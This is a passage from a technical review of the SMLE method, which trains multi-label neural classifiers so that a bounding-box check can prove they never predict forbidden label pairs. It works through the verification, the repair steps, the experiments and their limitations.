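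These experiments are only indirect evidence about exclusion pairs. The constraint layer can express all the rules in the datasets but cannot express exclusion pairs directly, so the datasets probably contain no directly stated exclusion pairs (author's inference). Buleshnyi and colleagues also caution that many of the rules are very simple. They did not compare their model comprehensively with semantic loss or probabilistic circuits, and they name ROAD-R as a harder test for future work.

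## Training a network whose compliance can be proved

A probabilistic layer guarantees compliance only if the system picks an allowed label set each time it runs, which can require a search. Francobaldi and Lombardi's SMLE method (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation, spelled SMiLE in Francobaldi's thesis) does the hard computation during training instead. It produces a classifier that still applies a separate threshold to each label, and a proof that no input makes the classifier predict a forbidden pair.

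### A network with built-in limits

SMLE divides a network into a backbone and an output layer. The backbone contains everything up to the last hidden layer and turns an input x into n hidden values h₁(x), …, h_n(x). The output layer turns these values into one logit per label. The backbone can have any size or design, but the output layer must be affine.

Between the two parts, SMLE adds a lower limit L_i and an upper limit U_i for each hidden value. It replaces h_i(x) with

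e_i = max(L_i, min(U_i, h_i(x))).

With limits of 0 and 2, for example, a hidden value of 2.7 becomes 2, and 1.4 stays the same. The logit for label k is then z_k = b_k + w_k · e, where b_k is the label's offset and w_k is its list of weights. Training adjusts the limits along with the rest of the network. The limits can be constants, or small networks can calculate them from the input.

The clipped values always lie in the box formed by the limits, so one can verify a rule by checking every point in the box instead of every input, without analyzing the backbone. In the exclusion experiments, the limits were constants and the rules applied to every input, so a single box covers all inputs, including images of pure noise.

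The check can't miss a violation, because the box contains every combination of hidden values that can reach the output layer. It can raise false alarms, because the box may also contain combinations that never occur. Take the earlier network with x between −1 and 1, where the hidden values are max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) and the logits are

z_u = 4e₁ − 1 and z_v = 4e₂ − 1.

One hidden value is always 0, so the network never predicts both labels. But with limits of 0 and 1, the box contains the point (1, 1), where both logits are 3, and the check reports a violation.

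Francobaldi's thesis measures how often such false alarms occur for linear rules. The networks learned a synthetic task with two inputs without any rules, and the check then tested each network against ten rules. About 15% of the reported counterexamples were false. Without a penalty on the size of the box, training pushed the limits apart. The two most effective penalties reduced the share of false counterexamples to below 2%, with little effect on the loss.

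These percentages don't show how the check behaves late in training, because the tested networks had not learned to obey the rules. Many of the alarms were therefore bound to be real, but every alarm is false for a network that already complies (author's observation).

In the thesis's experiments, each check had a limit of 300 seconds. The box check always finished, and its running time did not depend on the backbone. Exact verification of the plain network became intractable at medium size, although even the largest backbone had only 80 units.

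### One linear program per pair

With constant limits, checking an exclusion pair requires no yes-or-no variables (author's derivation). For labels u and v, one solves

maximise t subject to t ≤ b_u + w_u · e, t ≤ b_v + w_v · e, and L_i ≤ e_i ≤ U_i for every i.

This is a linear program with n + 1 variables. The highest possible t is the largest value that the smaller of the two logits can reach in the box. If it is negative, the network never predicts both labels. If it is 0 or more, the solution is a counterexample in the box. (If training has pushed a lower limit above the upper one, the formula for clipping always returns the lower limit, so one fixes e_i at L_i.)

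There is an even simpler way to solve it. As shown earlier for affine scores, the rule holds on a box exactly when some weighted average λz_u + (1 − λ)z_v is negative throughout the box. For a fixed λ, the average has weights a_i = λw_ui + (1 − λ)w_vi, and its maximum over the box is

λb_u + (1 − λ)b_v + the sum of max(a_i L_i, a_i U_i) over all i.

This maximum is piecewise linear in λ, and its slope can change only where some a_i is zero. It is therefore enough to check those values of λ, of which there are at most n, along with 0 and 1.

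Francobaldi and Lombardi instead search all pairs at once with a mixed-integer program that has a yes-or-no variable for each label and each pair. For exclusions with constant limits, solving one linear program per pair and keeping the highest result would find an equally strong counterexample. It would also independently check a finished network, which would be useful because the thesis's formula for the search appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the formula detects a violation only if the network breaks every exclusion at once.

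### The training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. **Gradient step.** The usual training algorithm adjusts the whole network to fit the data.
2. **Search.** A solver looks for a counterexample in the box. If it finds one, the method stores the clipped hidden values. If the store is full, it discards the oldest entry.
3. **Repair.** A solver finds the smallest change to the output layer that makes all stored counterexamples obey the rules. "Smallest" refers to the sum of squared changes in the weights and offsets.

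When the accuracy stops improving, the method stops taking gradient steps and repeats the search and the repair until it finds no counterexample or reaches an iteration limit. The final search proves compliance only if it finds no counterexample. The version in Francobaldi's thesis starts with ordinary training. If it reaches the iteration limit, it returns an upper bound on the size of the remaining violation.

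The search looks for a strong counterexample because repairing weak ones could make progress very slow. Francobaldi and Lombardi measure strength by how far the logits would have to shift to repair the violation. For an exclusion pair, the strength is the smaller of the two logits, since lowering that one to just below 0 is enough. In the X-ray example, each of the two violations has a strength of 1.3.

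### Choosing the repair

Exclusions differ most from linear rules in the repair step, because the solver also has to choose which label in each forbidden pair gets a negative logit.

| | Linear inequalities | Exclusion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement at each counterexample | All inequalities hold | One label in each forbidden pair has a negative logit |
| Yes-or-no variables in the repair | None | One per label and counterexample |
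| Type of problem | Quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time | Mixed-integer quadratic program |
| Counterexamples stored in the experiments | 1 | 10 |

With 14 labels and 10 counterexamples, the repair has 140 yes-or-no variables and therefore about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations. Many of these break the rules or are redundant. At each counterexample, only the maximal independent sets matter, and 14 labels have at most 162 of them. This leaves up to 162^10, or about 1.2 × 10^22, combinations (author's arithmetic). A solver can skip most of them, and evidently did in the experiments.

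Once the choices are fixed, the problem splits into a separate quadratic program for each label, because each label has its own weights and offset. For a single counterexample e, the cheapest way to lower z_k to 0 costs

z_k² / (1 + |e|²),

where |e|² is the sum of the squared hidden values. The denominator is the same for every label, so the repair minimises the sum of the squared logits that it removes. This is a weighted version of the minimum vertex cover problem, so the repair is NP-hard in general even with one counterexample (author's derivation).

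If the X-ray from the constructed example were the only stored counterexample, the repair would lower both findings, just as the correction with the smallest squared change did. A correction at inference would affect only that image, but this repair changes the output layer for all images.

If the limits are not negative, as one would expect after a ReLU layer, the smallest repair never raises a weight or an offset, so it can't raise any label's logit for any input (author's derivation). Repairs can therefore remove correct labels from other images but can't add any. Only gradient steps can raise the logits again, and the final phase has no gradient steps.

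### A repair worked through

The network with the false alarm at (1, 1) originally predicts u when x is at least 0.25 and v when x is at most −0.25. The table shows how four repairs to its output layer affect these predictions, ignoring the tiny margins that keep logits strictly below 0 (author's calculation).

| Output layer | Predicts u when | Predicts v when | Sum of squared changes | Whole box obeys the rule? |
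|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x ≥ 0.25 | x ≤ −0.25 | 0 | No |
| Smallest repair at (1, 1) | x ≥ 0.67 | x ≤ −0.25 | 3 | No |
| Smallest repair for the whole box | x ≥ 0.94 | x ≤ −0.30 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Smallest repair with z_u + z_v ≤ 0 | x ≥ 0.67 | x ≤ −0.67 | 6 | Yes |
| Each label also gets a weight of −3 on the other's hidden value | x ≥ 0.25 | x ≤ −0.25 | 18 | Yes |

After the repair at (1, 1), the next search finds the point (1, 0.4), where both logits are 0.6, so the loop has to continue. The smallest repair for the whole box almost eliminates u and leaves v nearly unchanged. (Its mirror image costs the same and almost eliminates v.)

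The last row loses no predictions, even though it changes the weights most. One hidden value is always 0, so the new negative weights never affect predictions on real inputs. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the classifier. Gradient steps in the main phase take the data into account, so they can steer the network towards solutions like the last row.

### Using the convex shortcut for the repair

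Requiring z_u + z_v < 0 for each exclusion pair would remove the yes-or-no variables and turn the repair into a quadratic program. With constant limits, it would also make the stored counterexamples unnecessary (author's derivation). The highest value of z_u + z_v in the box is

b_u + b_v + the sum of max(a_i L_i, a_i U_i) over all i, where a_i = w_ui + w_vi.

One can replace each maximum with a new variable r_i and require r_i ≥ a_i L_i and r_i ≥ a_i U_i. If b_u + b_v plus the sum of the r_i is also required to be slightly below 0, every point in the box satisfies the exclusion. For 55 pairs and 41 hidden values, this adds 2,255 ordinary variables, a moderate number for a quadratic program. A solution always exists, because an output layer with zero weights and negative offsets satisfies every condition.

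The condition rules out some legal scores, as shown earlier, but SMLE with constant limits already rules out many of them, because the logits that the box can produce form a convex set. Every network that passes the check must therefore satisfy, for each exclusion pair, an inequality

a·z_u + b·z_v < 0

throughout the box, with positive weights a and b that can differ from pair to pair. The shortcut only adds the requirement that a = b.

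For some exclusion graphs, this requirement doesn't restrict the predicted labels. Multiplying a label's weights and offset by a positive number never changes the sign of its logit, so it doesn't change which inputs receive the label. If the graph has no cycles, one can choose these multipliers label by label so that a = b for every pair. The X-ray graph has no cycles, so any set of predictions that SMLE can prove safe for it with a constant box is also possible under the shortcut. In a graph with cycles, different pairs may require conflicting multipliers, and the shortcut may then exclude useful networks.

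The shortcut still has drawbacks. Rescaling the logits changes the probabilities, and the repair may have to change the weights more, as in the example above (6 instead of 4.3). The effect on accuracy would have to be measured, and neither Francobaldi and Lombardi nor Francobaldi's thesis tests this variant. They do suggest other ways to reduce the computation needed for training, such as a simpler search or a linear measure of change in the repair.

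### The experiment on exclusion pairs

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on five public datasets with 6 to 14 labels and 194 to 2,417 examples, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. For each dataset, they counted how often each pair of labels occurs together and created three sets of rules from these counts. The mildest set forbids only the pairs with the lowest count, and the others forbid roughly the rarest 30% and 60% of pairs. With 14 labels, the strictest set forbids about 55 of the 91 pairs.

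They compared four approaches:

- **Preprocessing** changes the training labels so that they obey the rules, then trains an ordinary network.
- **Postprocessing** trains an ordinary network and replaces each forbidden prediction with the most probable allowed set.
- **SMLE** uses the same changed training labels as preprocessing, together with the training loop described above.
- **The oracle** changes the true labels of the test data to obey the rules, which shows the best accuracy that a compliant model could reach.

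The changed labels also affect what SMLE learns. Francobaldi and Lombardi change them with the same formula they use for predictions, but when the true labels are 0 or 1, the formula counts every change equally. It therefore removes as few labels as possible (author's derivation). If an X-ray is labeled both "no finding" and "effusion", removing either label is equally good under the formula, so the choice is arbitrary.

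All 15 SMLE models for exclusions (five datasets with three sets of rules each) ended training with no counterexample in the box, as did every SMLE model trained for linear rules. This is the strongest result of the experiment because each success proves compliance for all inputs, not just those tested.

SMLE's accuracy was close to that of the other methods and sometimes higher. The researchers trained each method only once per dataset and set of rules, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. The smallest test set has only about 39 examples. On a synthetic task with linear rules, the preprocessing models broke rules at rates above 50% in the worst cases. The researchers reported no such figure for exclusions, so it is unclear how many violations SMLE prevented on these datasets.

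### What the slowdown measures

SMLE took about twice as long per prediction as the preprocessing model, whichever rules applied, while postprocessing slowed prediction by a factor of up to 2^13 (8,192). Since SMLE and postprocessing both guarantee compliance, this difference in speed is the main practical argument for SMLE.

But a much faster exact correction is possible for problems of this size (author's derivation). It uses a list, made before deployment, of the exclusion graph's maximal independent sets (at most 162 for 14 labels). For each prediction, it replaces negative logits with 0, adds up the logits in each set and picks the set with the highest total. The labels in that set whose original logits are at least 0 form the most probable allowed set.

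This takes at most 162 · 14 = 2,268 additions. The network for the yeast data has layers of 41, 83 and 41 hidden units and needs about 11,600 multiplications, so the correction would take roughly a fifth as many operations as the network. Francobaldi and Lombardi used the general-purpose solver Gurobi for their optimisation problems. The measured slowdown probably comes more from setting up and solving a new problem for each example than from the difficulty of the problem.

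The same may apply to the factor of two for SMLE. Clipping 41 values takes only 82 comparisons, so most of the extra time is probably overhead (author's inference).

The argument for SMLE is stronger when there are many labels. With 100 labels, there can be far too many maximal independent sets to list, while an SMLE model needs no search at inference. But training would involve much larger repair problems, and the experiments do not go beyond 14 labels.

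### The accuracy of predicting nothing

The reported accuracy is hard to interpret because classifiers that predict few labels score high on the metric. Average class accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers for each label, averaged over the labels. Most labels do not apply to most examples, so "no" is often the correct answer. If c of the m labels apply to an example on average, a classifier that never predicts any label scores 1 − c/m.

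The table applies this formula to the dataset statistics in Francobaldi's thesis (author's calculation).

| Dataset | Examples | Labels | Average number of true labels | Score for predicting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-quality | 1,060 | 14 | 5.07 | 64% |
| Flags | 194 | 7 | 3.39 | 52% |
| Yeast | 2,417 | 14 | 4.23 | 70% |
| Foodtruck | 407 | 12 | 2.29 | 81% |
| CHD-49 | 555 | 6 | 2.58 | 57% |

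The average over the five datasets is about 65%. (The appendix to the 2024 preprint gives a range of roughly 2 to 26 true labels per example, but 26 is impossible with at most 14 labels.)

A classifier that predicts no labels would therefore pass the SMLE check and still reach a respectable accuracy. Its recall and F1 score would reveal the problem, but the published paper, its extended version and the thesis do not report either metric for the exclusion experiment.

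The accuracy for each dataset would give a lower bound on recall (author's derivation). Compared with predicting no labels, each correct label adds one correct answer and each false label removes one. A classifier is therefore more accurate than this baseline only if more than half of the labels it predicts are correct. On the yeast data, an accuracy of 80% would require an average of at least 1.4 correct labels per example, or a recall of at least 34%. But the results for exclusions appear only in a plot that combines all five datasets, so one can't calculate this bound from them.

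SMLE may lose some recall, because repairs tend to lower logits and the preprocessing removes some true labels before training. The original method's failure on rules that compare two inputs, mentioned earlier, is another reason to suspect this. Francobaldi and colleagues found that the boxes stayed large in that case, and that repairing the resulting strong counterexamples made the output layer almost constant. They solved this by letting repairs adjust the limits as well as the output layer. This made exact repairs impractical, so they used gradient steps instead.

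None of this shows that the exclusion models had low recall. Exclusions don't require similar outputs for similar inputs, so they put less pressure on the output layer to become constant. Still, average class accuracy could easily hide low recall.

### Convergence, rounding and scale

Nobody has proved that SMLE training always succeeds. Francobaldi and Lombardi say they have not yet analysed convergence in detail. Because the method discards old counterexamples, a later repair can in principle bring back a violation that an earlier one removed. A compliant output layer always exists, but it might predict nothing.

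Solver tolerances create another risk. The repair uses the constraint M·I_k ≥ z_k, where M is a large constant, to keep the logit z_k at or below 0 when the yes-or-no variable I_k is 0. But solvers accept values that are only approximately 0. If M is 1,000 and the solver treats 0.00001 as 0, the logit can be as high as 0.01, so the classifier can still predict the label. Francobaldi and Lombardi subtract a small margin from the left side to prevent this. They found the margin crucial for exclusions but unnecessary for linear rules.

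The SMLE paper leaves the robust handling of floating-point errors to future work. The problem is smaller for SMLE than for most networks because of its design (author's derivation). Clipping only compares numbers, so rounding errors in the backbone can't push a clipped value outside the box, however deep the backbone is. Only rounding in the output layer can affect the proof. With 41 hidden values in single precision, the error in a logit is at most about 0.0000025 times the sum of the absolute values of the terms added. If that sum is at most 100, the error is at most about 0.00025, so proving that a weighted average of the two logits stays below −0.001 leaves a large enough margin.

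The networks in the exclusion experiment were small, with 28 to 41 units in the last hidden layer, but the check should scale well because it does not involve the backbone. With 1,000 labels and 2,048 hidden values, checking all 499,500 pairs by the method above would take on the order of 10^10 operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. A repair with ten stored counterexamples would have 10,000 yes-or-no variables, and no experiment has shown whether a solver could handle that many inside a training loop (author's estimate).

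According to the thesis, SMLE also currently needs inputs of a fixed size, which excludes text of varying length. The thesis leaves the effect of the number of hidden values largely unexplored. This number could matter a lot for exclusions. More hidden values give the output layer more ways to separate two labels, but they also add dimensions in which the box can contain combinations that never occur.
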